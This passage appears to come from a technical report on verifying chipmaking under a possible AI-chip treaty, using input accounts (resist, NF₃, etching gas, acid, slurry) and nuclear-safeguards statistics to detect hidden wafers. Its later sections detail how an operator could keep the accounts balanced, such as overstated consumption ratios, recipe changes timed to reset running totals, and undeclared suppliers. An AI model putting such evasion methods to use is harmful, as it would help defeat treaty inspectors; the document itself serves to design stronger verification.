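The rule has a problem similar to that of the bridge at SMIC when one gas system supplies several fabs. The operator divides the gas among them with the same kind of model and the same tolerance, so one fab's hidden consumption could be counted as its neighbour's. Inspectors would want either a meter where the pipe splits or one account for all the fabs on the system.

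### Rules written for honest reporters

The IPCC guidelines advise a fab that fails the 20 percent test to revise its model until it passes. This is sensible when the aim is a good estimate of emissions, but a safeguards inspector would treat the failure as a finding, because the fab might have been making undeclared wafers. In that case, revising the model would raise the expected gas use per declared wafer until it also covered the gas used on the undeclared ones.

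Other provisions also depend on the fab's good faith. The fab can take the weight of a full container from the supplier's paperwork, and it chooses the 30 days for the test. Under the IPCC guidelines, it may leave research and the commissioning of new machines out of the model, although it must still count the gas they use. An operator could therefore blame an excess on either activity.

The clearest example is the account for fluorinated liquids, which fabs use to keep machines at a steady temperature. Leaving out the conversion from litres to kilograms, the balance is

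loss = opening stock + purchases − liquid in new machines + liquid from retired machines − closing stock − disposals

Suppose a fab starts the year with 4,000 litres and buys 9,000. It puts 2,500 into new machines, recovers 500 from retired ones, sends 1,000 away for recycling, and ends the year with 5,000. The loss is 5,000 litres. The IAEA would call this "material unaccounted for" and ask where it went. Under the climate rule, the fab reports all of it as emissions, even if someone stole 2,000 litres of it.

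None of this is a flaw in a climate rule, because companies that want to look clean have a reason to understate their emissions but hardly any reason to invent wafers for the model. An inspectorate could still use much of what the rule has produced, such as container records, heel factors and models of gas use. US fabs also have to report their annual production by surface area, according to the requirements reproduced by J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides. Dividing gas use by that area gives a consumption ratio, which for the example fab, with about 42,400 square metres, would be about 2.5 kg of NF₃ per square metre.

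### Why gas use follows wafers only loosely

The IPCC guidelines describe gas quantities as "only loosely correlated with production" and note that consumption varies widely between device types, such as memory and logic. They offer a method based on wafer area alone, but as a last resort for countries with no gas data.

Chamber cleaning is a large part of the reason. A deposition machine coats its own walls as well as the wafer, and the coating eventually flakes off and spoils wafers. The machine therefore stops after a set number of wafers, or a set thickness of film, and runs a cleaning gas through the chamber. The gas used per wafer is roughly

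g = G / n + k × s

where G is the gas that each cleaning takes however dirty the chamber is, n is the number of wafers between cleanings, k is the gas needed per micrometre of film, and s is the thickness of film each wafer adds.

Suppose G is 100 grams, k is 40 grams per micrometre and s is 0.2 micrometres (all invented values). The fab uses 28 grams of NF₃ per wafer if it cleans after every 5 wafers, and 18 grams if it cleans after every 10. Making that change on a single deposition step would save the example fab 6 tonnes of NF₃ a year. If the fab kept declaring 180 grams per wafer while using 170, it could use the saved gas to make about 35,000 undeclared wafers a year without creating a residual.

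A fab might lengthen the interval between cleanings for ordinary reasons, since each cleaning takes a machine out of production. Inspectors should therefore ask for both the gas used per cleaning and the number of cleanings, much as they would ask for resist per coat. They could check both against readings from the machine's mass flow controllers, the valves that set and measure its gas flows. Beu and colleagues recommend adding up these readings, but warn that a fab may not be able to measure the gas going to particular machines or processes.

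Nitrogen probably has the largest share of fixed use, meaning use that doesn't change with production, because fabs flush pipes and chambers with it to keep out air and moisture. If 80 percent of nitrogen use is fixed (an assumption) and production falls by 10 percent, nitrogen per wafer rises by 9 percent. Use of fluorinated gases probably follows production more closely, because idle machines can shut them off, but some machines run an extra cleaning before they restart.

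The lasers in deep ultraviolet lithography machines run on a gas that is mostly neon and need refilling from time to time, so neon consumption should rise with exposures. But neon doesn't react with anything, so a fab can collect the used gas, purify it and reuse it. A fab that recovers 70 percent of its neon buys 30 units for every 100 it uses. Raising recovery to 72 percent cuts this to 28, so the same purchases would cover 7 percent more exposures. Inspectors would therefore learn little from neon deliveries without a meter on the recycling plant. Even with one, neon accounting would not cover EUV layers, because EUV machines make their light without these lasers.

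Savings may lower the consumption ratios of other inputs too. Imec, a Belgian research centre, has used its own fab to look for ways to use less fluorinated etching gas, hydrogen and water, according to eeNews Europe's *imecs virtual fab models climate impact of chipmaking processes*.

### Acid, peroxide and slurry

Fabs mix sulphuric acid with hydrogen peroxide to strip resist and clean wafers. Older machines dip a batch of wafers in a tank of the hot mixture. The operator changes the liquid after a set number of wafers or hours, whichever comes first, and tops up the peroxide between changes because it breaks down in the heat.

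A fab might change the acid in a 100-litre tank every 12 hours or every 1,000 wafers, whichever comes first. The tank uses 0.1 litres per wafer if 1,000 wafers pass through before the change, but 0.17 if only 600 do. In the second case, the fab could declare the 600 wafers and process 400 undeclared ones without using more acid. Inspectors can therefore learn almost nothing about hidden wafers from a tank's acid consumption unless the tank is already running at capacity. Newer machines spray each wafer separately, and their acid use per wafer should be much steadier, although some collect and reuse the acid.

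A new recipe can also change a fab's chemical use by more than any diversion would. Gallagher (2025) described how imec replaced a cleaning process that alternated between ozonated water and hydrofluoric acid, removing about a nanometre of silicon per cycle, with a single step in a mixture of the two. The new recipe used less per wafer, and Gallagher's chart of electricity, chemicals and water shows changes of 67 and 31 percent. As intended, the wafers had matching dimensions, equivalent defects and comparable electrical resistance, so inspectors couldn't tell from a finished wafer which recipe the fab had used.

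Polishing slurry looks more promising, because a polishing machine normally feeds it onto the pad throughout each polish. At an assumed 200 millilitres a minute and one minute per polish, each pass uses 0.2 litres. A wafer with 15 polished layers would use 3 litres, and 3,600 hidden wafers nearly 11,000 litres, which would be hard to bring in unnoticed. The particles also tend to clump with age, so a fab couldn't easily draw on an old stockpile. But polishing takes longer as the pad wears, which raises slurry use per wafer, and fabs often dilute a concentrate on site. Inspectors would have to meter the concentrate, because an operator could make it go further by adding more water.

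### Measured use per wafer

*The 1.7 Kilogram Microchip* (Williams, Ayres and Heller, 2002), the classic public source on what a fab uses, is a life-cycle study of the materials and energy needed for a single 32-megabyte memory chip. Making one chip, which weighed 2 grams, took 1.2 kg of fossil fuel and 72 grams of chemicals, according to *Microchip has macro impact on environment, UNU study finds* (2003) in UNU Update, the newsletter of the university where Williams worked.

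Their main data came from an anonymous chipmaker and described memory production in about 1998. The table gives some of the figures, with the last column scaled to the area of a 300 mm wafer.

| Input | Grams per cm² of wafer | Per 300 mm wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 440 | 311 kg |
| Sulphuric acid (96%) | 7.85 | 5.5 kg |
| Hydrogen peroxide (30%) | 4.43 | 3.1 kg |
| Polishing slurry | 0.29 | 200 g |
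| Nitrous oxide | 0.072 | 51 g |
| Hexafluoroethane (C₂F₆) | 0.050 | 35 g |
| Nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃) | 0.0023 | 1.6 g |
| All chemicals, without nitrogen and other elemental gases | 45.2 | 32 kg |

These ratios are too old to use. The IPCC's factors imply at least 35 times as much NF₃ as the old figure, probably because fabs of that time cleaned their chambers mostly with other gases, such as C₂F₆. The old slurry figure covers only about one polishing pass at the rate assumed above. Nitrous oxide use has changed much less. The IPCC's average emission factor implies 71 to 92 grams per 300 mm wafer, less than twice the old figure.

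Williams and colleagues also compared their chipmaker with other sources, and the results differed enormously.

| Quantity per cm² of wafer | Range among sources |
|---|---|
| Chemicals used | 9.6 to 610 g |
| Elemental gases, mostly nitrogen | 445 to 924 g |
| Water, in a 1996 survey of US fabs | 5 to 29 litres |
| Electricity | 1.4 to 1.6 kWh |

Williams and colleagues attribute most of the spread in the chemical figures to differences in date and product mix. The water survey is more telling because it compared fabs in one country in one year and still found a sixfold range. A standard ratio for the whole industry would therefore be useless for safeguards.

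The sources agree most closely on electricity, but two of the four are national averages, which hide differences between fabs. Electricity use would also be a weak signal of extra wafers because heating, ventilation and air conditioning run regardless of production and, according to one estimate in the study, take about half of a fab's electricity.

Williams and colleagues also used a consumption ratio to check the emissions that fabs declared. They reasoned that almost none of a fab's chemicals end up in the chip, so use and emissions should be nearly equal. They scaled up their chipmaker's use to all the wafers the United States consumed and compared it with the emissions American fabs had reported to a federal inventory of toxic releases. For four acids and ammonia, the estimated use was 10 to 96 times the declared emissions. They concluded that the inventory undercounted, possibly because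 plants below a threshold of 11.3 tonnes per chemical didn't have to report. This was a material balance with very crude ratios, so it could detect only a very large gap.

The best current data are probably in imec's virtual fab model, which eeNews Europe describes as calibrated against imec's physical fab. DIGITIMES reports that the model collects the energy, materials, chemicals and gases for each process step, but the public version is more limited, with figures such as carbon dioxide, electricity and water for processes from 28 nanometres onward. imec (2024) puts a 3-nanometre logic wafer at 1,941 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent if the fab treats none of its exhaust. That total includes electricity and the production of materials, so it can't be converted into kilograms of any one gas.

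Two of the model's results are useful for the accounts. Water use rises and falls with the number of process steps, which supports declaring inputs per step instead of per wafer. A change of method can also alter the total for the same chip generation. Semiconductor Digest (2025) reports that switching from the older immersion lithography to EUV at 7 nanometres significantly reduces energy use per wafer. Inspectors with access to the full model could use it to spot a fab whose declared ratios were far from normal, but a generic model couldn't settle a dispute over 1 percent.

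### The gases with the tightest ratios

Etching gases such as C₄F₆ look like the best choice for this accounting. An etching machine usually handles one wafer at a time and feeds in gas at a set rate for about the same time on each one. According to Beu and colleagues, the machine controls gas flow tightly when it repeats a recipe. Their factors for 300 mm plants list C₄F₆ and several similar gases only under etching and wafer cleaning, whereas NF₃ appears under four kinds of process. Inspectors would therefore not have to subtract a large amount used for chamber cleaning.

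The table gives assumed errors, each as one standard deviation, for an annual account in which inspectors weigh all the containers and measure the main recipes themselves.

| Source of error | Etching gas | NF₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Gas per wafer pass or per cleaning | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Heels and containers in service | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Cleaning schedule and film thickness | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Chamber conditioning, idle machines and monitor wafers | 0.4% | 0.8% |
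| Combined, if the errors are independent | 0.7% | 1.8% |

With the same effort, a fab might get the uncertainty down to 1.5 percent for slurry, and to 3 percent for acid and peroxide if it sprays wafers one at a time. For nitrogen and neon, the uncertainty would probably be above 5 percent. These figures are guesses, since no fab has published such an account. Even for the etching gases, the uncertainty is higher than the 0.4 percent estimated for resist, and it is four to nine times too large for those gases alone to reveal the wafers for 100,000 H100s.

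The gases with the steadiest ratios are also easy to smuggle, because each wafer needs so little of them. If a wafer takes 10 grams of C₄F₆ (an assumption), 3,600 hidden wafers need only 36 kg, which would fit in a few cylinders. The US rule doesn't require a heel measurement for a gas if a fab uses less than 50 kg of it in a year. The same wafers would need 648 kg of NF₃, more than one 500 kg container holds. Matching serial numbers with the supplier's records would therefore matter most for the small cylinders.

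## The smallest diversion the combined accounts could detect

The best resist and gas accounts are each between two and nine times too uncertain to reveal the diversion of enough wafers for 100,000 H100s. Inspectors could close several of these accounts every month, though, and should be able to detect smaller diversions by combining the results. How much smaller depends mostly on whether the errors are independent.

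### The example fab

The calculations here follow one fab through a year. The error figures are assumptions, since no fab has published an account of this kind.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Wafer starts | 50,000 a month, 600,000 a year |
| Balance periods | 12 a year |
| Usable H100-size dies per wafer | 28, counting only perfect dies |
| Significant quantity | 100,000 H100s, or 1,600 to 3,600 wafers |
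| Chance of a false alarm | 5% |
| Chance of missing a diversion | 5% |
| Measurement errors | Normally distributed, with a known sigma |
| Hidden wafers | Use as much of each input as the average declared wafer |

Allowing a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 5 percent chance of missing a diversion gives the 3.29-sigma rule used for nuclear plants. If the fab can sell dies with faulty units switched off, about 46 dies per wafer are usable instead of 28, and every die count below is 1.6 times as large.

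Sigma for the year's account, in wafers, comes from

σ² = N² (σr² / T + σs²)

where

- N is the number of wafers the fab makes in a year,
- T is the number of balance periods,
- σr is the random error of one period's balance, as a share of that period's output,
- σs is the systematic error, as a share of output.

Only the random part shrinks as T grows. A 2 percent random error in each month comes to 0.58 percent over the year.

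| Error in the account | Sigma for the year, in wafers | Smallest detectable diversion, in wafers | In perfect H100-size dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a month, all random | 3,460 | 11,400 | 320,000 |
| 2%, all systematic | 12,000 | 39,500 | 1.1 million |
| 2% random and 2% systematic | 12,500 | 41,100 | 1.15 million |
| 0.1% systematic, in the wafer count | 600 | 2,000 | 55,000 |

The smallest detectable diversion is three to seven times the significant quantity with random error alone, and 11 to 25 times with a 2 percent systematic error alone. Adding the random error to the systematic error makes almost no difference. To improve such an account, inspectors should therefore focus on calibration and on measuring consumption ratios, since closing the balance more often would help very little.

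The wafer count is much more sensitive. The smallest diversion it could detect is 2,000 wafers, and a significant quantity is 1,600 to 3,600 wafers. If a treaty set the significant quantity at 10,000 H100s, though, even this detection limit would be five to twelve times too high.

Keeping the error to 0.1 percent, or 600 wafers a year, would also be difficult. A fab that scraps 2 percent of its starts scraps 12,000 wafers a year, so inspectors would have to know that number to within 5 percent and track monitor wafers just as closely. The count also misses wafers made from undeclared blanks, which inspectors could detect only by accounting for the other inputs.

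*Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a nuclear plant that handles 100 significant quantities a year and measures them to 0.5 percent. Its sigma is half a significant quantity, but reliable detection requires a sigma of less than a third. The example fab handles between 167 and 375 significant quantities a year, so at 0.5 percent its sigma would be 0.8 to 1.9 significant quantities.

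### Adding inputs together

Each input gives a separate estimate of how many wafers the fab made, so inspectors can average the estimates. If n inputs have the same error σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the error of the average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and a correlation of 1 means they are always identical. If three balances each have an error of 5 percent, their average has an error of 2.9 percent when the errors are independent and 4.1 percent when the correlation is 0.5.

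The smallest diversion that a single balance with a 5 percent error could detect is about 99,000 wafers a year. Three independent balances would lower this to 57,000, but three with a correlation of 0.5 would lower it only to 81,000. Adding more correlated balances would help little. Ten would still leave an error of 3.7 percent, and no number of them could reduce it below 3.5 percent, the part of the error they all share.

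Real inputs also have different errors, so inspectors should give more weight to those with smaller errors. If the errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to 1/σ², where σ is each input's error. The annual errors assumed earlier for inspectors who make their own measurements were 0.4 percent for resist, 0.7 percent for etching gas, 1.5 percent for slurry and 1.8 percent for NF₃. With these weights, resist counts for 69 percent of the average and etching gas for 23 percent. The combined error is 0.33 percent, and the smallest detectable diversion is 6,600 wafers.

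The smallest diversion that the resist account alone could detect would be 7,900 wafers, so adding the other three accounts lowers the limit by only about a sixth. Inspectors would still want them, because an operator who had found a way to hide resist would also have to hide three other materials.

### Why the inputs err together

The 6,600 figure assumes that the errors are independent, which they wouldn't be. Inspectors calculate the expected use of every input from the same declaration of what the fab made. If the declaration is wrong, all the expected amounts are wrong in the same direction.

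The mix of products is the most likely source of trouble. Suppose a fab makes product A with 70 layers and product B with 40, and each layer takes the same amount of every input. The fab declares 30,000 wafers of A and 20,000 of B a month, but actually makes 29,000 of A and 21,000 of B. The declared total of 50,000 wafers is correct, but the declaration implies 2.9 million layers and the fab printed 2.87 million. Inspectors would overestimate its use of resist, gas, slurry and acid by about 1 percent each.

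The surplus would be enough for about 430 hidden wafers of A a month, or 5,100 a year, which is more than a significant quantity. If the blank wafers came from an undeclared source, every account would balance. Averaging the four inputs wouldn't help, because all four would be wrong by the same amount. The misdeclaration could also be accidental, for example if a fab changed its plans late in the month and updated its records afterwards.

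Inputs that only some products need can expose a wrongly declared product mix. Suppose A has 12 EUV layers and B has none. The declaration then implies 360,000 EUV coats a month, but the fab applies about 353,000, including those on its hidden wafers. Its EUV resist use would be 1.9 percent below the expected amount, even though its total resist use matched. Inspectors who measured EUV resist to 0.4 percent could detect that shortfall, as long as they checked for use below the expected amount as well as above it. They could also check the mix by sampling wafers on the factory floor and reading the exposure counts for each product's masks.

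The accounts share other errors. Inspectors take the number of wafers that passed through each layer from the fab's logs, and a mistake in the logs would affect every input. Meters calibrated by the same laboratory could all read high.

### An error budget for the year

The table adds assumed values for two of these shared errors to the separate errors of the four inputs.

| Source of error | Share of annual output | Wafers (one sigma) |
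|---|---|---|
| Separate errors of the four inputs, combined | 0.33% | 2,000 |
| Product mix | 0.3% | 1,800 |
| Count of wafers through each layer | 0.2% | 1,200 |
| Total | 0.49% | 2,900 |

By the 3.29-sigma rule, the smallest detectable diversion is about 9,700 wafers a year, or 1.6 percent of output. That is enough for 270,000 H100s if only perfect dies are usable, nearly three times the significant quantity of 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the fab were making Rubin accelerators and the treaty rated them by their 8-bit speed, a significant quantity would take only 380 to 900 wafers, and the smallest detectable diversion would be 11 to 26 times that.

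Inspectors would sometimes detect smaller diversions. With this budget, hiding 3,600 wafers would set off an alarm about 34 percent of the time, and hiding 1,600 about 14 percent. The IAEA uses detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 percent, which it labels low, medium and high, when it decides how many items to sample. A one-in-three chance of exposure might deter a company, but probably not a government that expected to explain away an alarm.

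If the test were repeated each year and the results were independent, a fab that hid 3,600 wafers a year would have a 71 percent chance of causing an alarm within three years. The actual chance would be lower if, as is probable, the errors that make up most of the error budget last from one year to the next. A fab that escaped detection in the first year would then be likely to escape it again.

The wafer count should not be added to the average. Its error is only 0.1 percent, so the weighting formula would give it 96 percent of the weight. If an operator then used smuggled blanks, the wafer count would show nothing missing and the other inputs would barely move the average. The fab could hide about 48,000 wafers before inspectors could reliably detect the diversion, compared with 9,700 if inspectors used the other inputs alone.

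Inspectors should therefore test the wafer count and the other inputs separately. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, they would allow each test a 2.5 percent chance, which raises the factor of 3.29 to about 3.6. The detection limits become 2,200 wafers for diversions from declared blanks and 10,600 for wafers made from undeclared ones.

### Testing month by month

A balance closed once a year may come too late, since a hidden wafer could become a working accelerator in a little over five months. Inspectors would also want to test the monthly figures, but frequent tests are bad at detecting slow diversion. Suppose somebody hides 300 wafers a month, or 3,600 a year, and the account's only error is a random one of 2 percent, or 1,000 wafers, each month. One test of the year's total, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, would detect this 27 percent of the time. Twelve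 separate monthly tests, with the same chance of a false alarm over the whole year, would detect it only 11 percent of the time.

If a diverter spreads the loss in the way hardest to detect, a plant that closes its balance once a year detects it better than one that closes its balance every 30 days. Bonner and colleagues recount that some people in the 1980s expected more frequent balances to detect losses better, before later work showed this result. The result does not hold for abrupt losses. If the fab made all 3,600 hidden wafers in one burst and used the materials over three months that happened to match a quarterly balance, four quarterly tests would detect the loss 44 percent of the time, again with a 5 percent false-alarm rate for the year.

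Inspectors can get some of both advantages from a cumulative sum, the kind of running total that nuclear inspectors can keep of weekly balances. The usual form is Page's test, named after the statistician E. S. Page:

Pⱼ = max(0, Pⱼ₋₁ + Rⱼ / σⱼ − k)

where

- Pⱼ is the running total after month j, starting from zero,
- Rⱼ is that month's residual, in wafers,
- σⱼ is the sigma of that month's residual,
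- k is an allowance that inspectors subtract every month.

The inspectors raise an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h. Suppose sigma is 1,000 wafers, k is 0.5, and the residuals in four successive months are +800, +1,200, −300 and +1,500 wafers. The total is then 0.3, 1.0, 0.2 and 1.2 in those months, so if h is 4 there is no alarm yet.

The allowance, k, determines which size of loss the test detects fastest. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that k should be half the monthly loss that inspectors most want to detect, measured in sigmas. The limit, h, then sets how often false alarms occur. The statistical software company SAS publishes tables of the average time to an alarm. The table below applies its figures for k = 0.5 and h = 4 to the example fab, with random error only. At these settings, a false alarm occurs on average once every 335 months, or about 28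 years.

| Wafers hidden each month | Average months until the alarm | Wafers hidden by then |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 77 | 19,300 |
| 500 | 27 | 13,300 |
| 1,000 | 8.4 | 8,400 |
| 2,000 | 3.3 | 6,700 |
| 3,000 | 2.2 | 6,600 |

On average, even the fastest diversion reaches 6,600 wafers, more than a significant quantity, before it triggers an alarm. The slowest takes over six years to detect. If the random monthly error were only 0.5 percent, a diversion of 250 wafers a month would equal one sigma, and inspectors would detect it after about 8 months and 2,100 wafers.

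In *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, Burr, Bonner and colleagues suggest running two Page's tests together, because no single setting suits both slow and fast diversion. According to SAS's tables, a test with k = 0.25 and h = 8 and a test with k = 1 and h = 2.5 each give a false alarm about once in 60 years. The first, which has the smaller allowance, detects 500 hidden wafers a month after 29 months on average, and the second after 68. For 3,000 wafers a month, the times are 3.5 and 1.9 months. Running both tests would roughly double the number of false alarms.

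Burr and colleagues point out that most safeguards studies assume a yearly decision, so a plant can lower its chance of detection by taking half the material in one year and half in the next. In the example fab with random error only, hiding 11,400 wafers in one year would cause an alarm 95 percent of the time. Splitting them over two years would lower this to 75 percent. A Page's test that continues past the end of the year doesn't have this weakness, though a diverter could respond by taking the wafers even more slowly.

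### When errors carry over from month to month

The times to an alarm in SAS's tables assume that each month's error is independent of the last. In a real account some errors reverse and others persist, which greatly affects what sequential tests can achieve.

An error in measuring stock at the end of one month reverses in the next month's balance. If the operator overestimates the gas in the connected containers at the end of March, the March balance shows too little use and the April balance too much. In the NF₃ container example in the section on gases, the error was 6.5 percent of a month's use but only 0.5 percent of a year's, less than the formula for random errors would predict. Errors in consumption ratios do not reverse in this way, because a ratio that is 1 percent too high in March will normally be 1 percent too high in April.

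Bonner and colleagues simulated both situations for a nuclear plant with twelve monthly balances. In each, somebody took 0.3 of a monthly sigma every month. When the plant held ten months' worth of material in stock, most of the error came from the stock and reversed the next month, and the best practical tests detected the loss 74 percent of the time. When the plant held only one month's worth, systematic errors carried over from month to month, and the best practical test detected it 13 percent of the time. Even a test designed with full knowledge of the loss pattern would have managed only 15 percent. (Sigma differed between the two plants, so the losses in kilograms did too.)

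A fab's chemical accounts would mostly resemble those of the plant with the small stock, because inspectors can count sealed bottles and the main uncertainty is in the ratios. If the example fab has a 2 percent random error and a 2 percent systematic error, a test of the year's total detects 300 hidden wafers a month 9 percent of the time, down from 27 percent.

Where errors do reverse, inspectors can remove much of the error by predicting each month's figure from the earlier ones and testing only the difference. In the simulation with the large stock, this raised the detection rate of a single Page's test from 18 to 71 percent. Bonner and colleagues recommend the method in general, but found that it sometimes does worse than a test of the raw figures.

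Inspectors can also correct for systematic errors by comparing a fab with its own past. If the ratio is always 2 percent too high, the residual is always about 2 percent too low, and inspectors can correct later months for this. With the first year as a baseline and a random error of 2 percent a month, the smallest change they could reliably detect in the second year would be about 16,100 wafers, compared with 39,500 if they couldn't remove the systematic error.

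The baseline is useful only if the fab was honest when the inspectors recorded it. If a fab hid 1,000 wafers a month from the day the accounts opened, the baseline would already reflect them, and the accounts would show no change in the second year. Inspectors would therefore need to measure the ratio themselves at the start.

### Ramp-ups and recipe changes

A baseline also stops being valid when the fab changes. New fabs usually increase production over many months, which changes how much material each wafer needs.

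Suppose that 10 percent of a fab's use of some gas at full production is fixed, and that the fab is running at 25,000 wafers a month on its way to 50,000. It uses as much gas as 27,500 wafers would take at full production. If inspectors apply the full-production ratio of gas to wafers, the residual is 2,500 wafers. With a 2 percent monthly error, sigma is 500 wafers, so the residual is five sigma and Page's test would raise an alarm in the first month, although nobody has hidden anything.

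The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If inspectors measure the ratio at half production and keep using it, they will expect 10 percent too much gas when the fab reaches 50,000 wafers a month. The operator could then make about 5,600 hidden wafers a month with a residual of zero, and exceed a significant quantity in the first month. In principle, declaring fixed use separately avoids both errors, but in a new fab the fixed use also changes as engineers add machines and learn how often to clean them. During a ramp-up, inspectors should probably rely on wafer counts and exposure logs instead of gas accounts.

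A recipe change has a similar effect but starts on a known date. If a new recipe uses 1 percent more of an input than the old one, the residual rises by 500 wafers a month. If it uses 1 percent less, the operator can hide 500 wafers a month and Page's total will stay near zero. Inspectors can look for unexplained reductions by running a second Page's test on negative residuals. According to SAS's tables, running both tests halves the average time between false alarms, from 335 months to 168, but does not delay the detection of a loss.

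When a recipe changes, it would be better for inspectors to carry the running total forward than to reset it to zero. They would measure the new ratio and increase sigma to allow for the uncertainty in that measurement. Resetting would be simpler, but it would discard the evidence from earlier months. An operator who was hiding 1,000 wafers a month, and expected an alarm after about eight months, could then avoid it by introducing a new recipe every six.

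### False alarms across many accounts

Inspectors would be running many accounts, so even a 5 percent false-alarm rate on each would produce many false alarms. If they kept monthly accounts for wafers, mask exposures, resist, etching gas, NF₃ and slurry at 20 advanced fabs, they would run 1,440 tests a year. At 5 percent per test, they would get about 72 false alarms a year, and at the 1 percent the IAEA gives as an example, about 14.

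To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole system at 5 percent a year, the inspectors would have to raise each threshold to about four sigma. Assuming a 2 percent random error, the smallest monthly diversion they could reliably detect in the example fab would then rise from 3,300 wafers to 5,600.

With Page's tests in place of separate monthly ones, the 120 accounts would produce about four false alarms a year at k = 0.5 and h = 4. Raising h to 6 would cut this to about one every two years, but the fab that hid 1,000 wafers a month would then have 12 months on average before an alarm instead of 8. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* makes the same point about nuclear plants, where no single test is both the most sensitive and the fastest.

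Most alarms would be false even with a low false-alarm rate, because diversion would presumably be rare. Suppose one fab in a hundred hides enough wafers in a given year for inspectors to detect it 95 percent of the time, and each honest fab has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Only about 16 percent of alarms would then come from fabs that had hidden wafers. Inspectors therefore couldn't accuse a fab on the basis of an alarm alone. They would need a routine, fairly cheap response, such as weighing a week's bottles or measuring the consumption ratio again, before anyone involved a government.

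They could also wait for two accounts to agree before acting. If the accounts are independent and each has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, both will give a false alarm in the same period only 0.25 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to about 1.2 percent. A wrong product mix would make several accounts exceed their limits together, and this single mistake might look like strong confirmation.

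All of these rates assume that inspectors know sigma, but in a new system they would have to estimate it from a few visits. Burr and colleagues worked out how this affects comparisons of operators' and inspectors' measurements. In their example, inspectors have ten paired measurements from each of three earlier inspections, and the random and systematic errors are equal. If they set the threshold at the textbook 1.65 sigma, the false-alarm rate has only a 38 percent chance of being 5 percent or less. To be 99 percent sure that the rate is no more than 5 percent, they need a threshold of 2.94 sigma, or 4.23 sigma if the systematic error is four times the random error.

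For a fab, a threshold of 2.94 sigma would increase the smallest detectable diversion by about 40 percent, and 4.23 sigma by nearly 80 percent, until inspectors had collected more data. The fab's engineers and the inspectors would also have to agree on how to calculate sigma. Nuclear specialists still needed to agree on this after decades of practice, and *Statistical error model-based and GUM-based analysis of measurement uncertainties in nuclear safeguards* (Alique, Aregbe and colleagues, 2022) was an attempt to reconcile the methods that different groups were using.

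### Small fabs and large ones

If the percentage errors stay the same, the smallest detectable diversion is proportional to the fab's output. The significant quantity is the same for every fab, so the accounts work much better at a small one.

| Account | 5,000 wafers a month | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a month, all random | 1,100 | 11,400 | 22,800 |
| 2%, all systematic | 3,900 | 39,500 | 79,000 |
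| Four inputs with shared errors (0.49%) | 970 | 9,700 | 19,400 |
| Wafer count (0.1%) | 200 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| Significant quantity, as a share of annual starts | 2.7–6% | 0.3–0.6% | 0.13–0.3% |

At a fab starting 5,000 wafers a month, the four inputs together could reveal a diversion of as few as 970 wafers, or about 27,000 H100s, which is well below a significant quantity of 100,000 H100s. The wafer count could reveal a diversion of as few as 200 wafers, which is small enough for a significant quantity of 10,000 H100s. At a fab starting 100,000 wafers a month, even the wafer count is slightly too uncertain to detect a diversion of 100,000 H100s.

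The percentages probably wouldn't stay the same in a small fab. It has fewer pumps and meters, so their separate errors average out less. The 200 resist pumps assumed earlier, each with an independent error of 1 percent, gave a total error of 0.07 percent, while 20 pumps would give 0.22 percent. Small fabs also tend to run more experiments and change products more often. Even if the combined error doubled to 1 percent, the limit would be about 2,000 wafers, still near the bottom of the range for a significant quantity.

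A separate account for AI products would give inspectors much the same advantage at a large fab, since it would cover only about 5,500 of the 50,000 wafer starts a month. They could keep such an account for mask exposures, and perhaps for a resist that only those products use, but not for a gas that every machine draws from the same pipe.

A state with ten small fabs could take 360 wafers from each and collect 3,600. No single fab's account would reveal this, because the smallest detectable diversion at each is 970 wafers. But inspectors could add the ten residuals together. If the errors at the ten fabs were independent, the smallest detectable total would be about 3,100 wafers, compared with 9,700 for one fab as large as all ten combined. This is a good reason to calibrate each fab's instruments against a different standard. However, the errors would no longer be independent if the state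 misdeclared the product mix at all ten fabs in the same direction.

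## Diversions that leave the accounts balanced and the checks that would add to them

The detection limits worked out so far assume that hidden wafers push the residual above zero. An operator who knows how the residual is calculated can prevent this, either by raising the amount inspectors expect the fab to use or by keeping some of the real use off the books. More frequent balances and better statistics won't help, because the figures already agree.

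### Ratios that were too high from the start

Suppose a fab declares W wafers of one product, hides H more, and overstates its consumption ratio by a share x. With L layers and a true ratio of c, the residual is

R = (W + H) × L × c − W × L × c × (1 + x) = L × c × (H − xW)

This is zero when H = xW. The example fab declares 600,000 wafers a year, so an overstatement of 0.6 percent would cover 3,600 hidden wafers. An overstatement of 2 percent would cover 12,000, enough for 336,000 H100s even if only perfect dies are usable. The operator would have to overstate every input by about the same share, since any input with an accurately declared ratio would show a surplus.

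The best check is a baseline run, in which inspectors measure the ratio themselves. If they can measure it for resist to 0.3 percent, they would catch a 0.6 percent overstatement about 64 percent of the time and a 1 percent overstatement (5,900 wafers a year) 95 percent of the time.

An operator might then overstate a use that is harder to witness, such as the resist used to flush pipes. Verifying the plant's design would help here, as the IAEA does when it compares a nuclear building with the drawings the state submitted. A resist line 20 metres long with an inner diameter of 4 millimetres holds about a quarter of a litre. If the fab declared a litre for every flush of that line, inspectors with the drawings could ask why.

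Unannounced visits would do little to stop a fab from dispensing extra resist only while inspectors watch. An enrichment plant must let inspectors in within two hours, which is too little time to rebuild pipework, but a fab could load a different recipe in minutes. Inspectors would need sealed meters that had been recording before they arrived. An operator could keep the readings unchanged by always dispensing the larger amount, but would then save no resist for hidden wafers. Since a fab may have 200 resist pumps, inspectors could meter a few at a time and move the meters without warning.

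### Supplies from outside the accounts

A fab can also report an accurate ratio and make its hidden wafers from undeclared materials. The residual then stays at zero because the accounts leave out both the extra materials and the extra wafers. Inspectors would normally look for undeclared deliveries in suppliers' records, but this check fails if the supplier is also outside the accounts.

The quantities are small enough to make this plausible. By the earlier estimates, making 300 hidden wafers a month would take 12 boxes of blanks, about ten one-gallon bottles of resist, 54 kg of NF₃ and 900 litres of slurry. Even with acids and other gases, a month's supply would probably fit in one or two trucks.

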